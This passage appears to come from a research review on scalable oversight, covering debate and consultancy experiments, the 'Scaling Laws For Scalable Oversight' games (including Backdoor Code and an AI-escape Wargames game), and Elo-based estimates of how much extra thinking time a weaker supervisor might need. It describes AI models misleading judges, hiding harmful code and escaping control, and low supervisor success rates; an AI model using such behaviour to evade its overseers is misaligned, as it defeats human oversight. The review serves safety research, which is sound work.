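When the consultant could choose its own answer, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but they also doubted it more often when it was right.

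Two smaller tests by Kenton and colleagues come close to varying the judge's time. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or reduced its accuracy, and three rounds of debate were no better than one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges may have relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments. These models are long out of date and weren't specially trained to reason at length, so newer judges might make better use of extra time.

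The evidence about people is also limited. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judged a human consultant, many of their mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. More time would help only if the judges could use it to find that evidence. Irving and colleagues cite one experiment in which people in a hurry relied more on their existing beliefs to judge arguments, and a later one that found no such effect.

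*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how the gap in ability between two models affects supervision. It used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, as a rough measure of general ability, and had models of different strengths play four games against each other. The table gives its estimates of how often supervision succeeds when the stronger model is 400 points ahead.

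| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden enemy among its members | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the stronger model gained more from extra ability than the supervisor did, because it was more likely to write a program that worked, not because it hid the harmful behaviour better.

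These estimates come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results of single games. The estimates also allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, and assume the chain has whatever number of links works best. A chain fails if any link fails, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. The games are much simpler than real supervision.

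Engels and colleagues compared more and less capable supervisors, not supervisors with more and less time, so their results don't show how much extra time would make up for lower capability. Elo ratings can still give a rough estimate. A supervisor that succeeds 10% of the time is about 380 points behind the AI it supervises. If each doubling of its thinking time added 50 points, it would need about 200 times as long to succeed half the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need nearly 13 million times as long, and more if the gain from each doubling shrank as it does in chess. Catching half of a dangerous AI's mistakes is not enough, so useful supervision may require a much larger speed-up than succeeding half the time does.

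Leong suggested a direct test in 2024. A stronger model would run slowly while a weaker one ran fast, and researchers would see whether the weaker model could supervise work that it couldn't supervise at equal speed. His StarCraft experiment instead tested whether a slowed model would lose a game.

Kenton and colleagues' setup would be a good starting point. Researchers could keep the stronger models' arguments the same and vary how many tokens a judge trained to reason at length gets, from its usual number to ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many. They should include questions that the judge can't answer alone with any of these token limits. Otherwise the judge might use the extra tokens to solve the problem itself, and its success would be little evidence that it could supervise a mind whose answers it could never have found.
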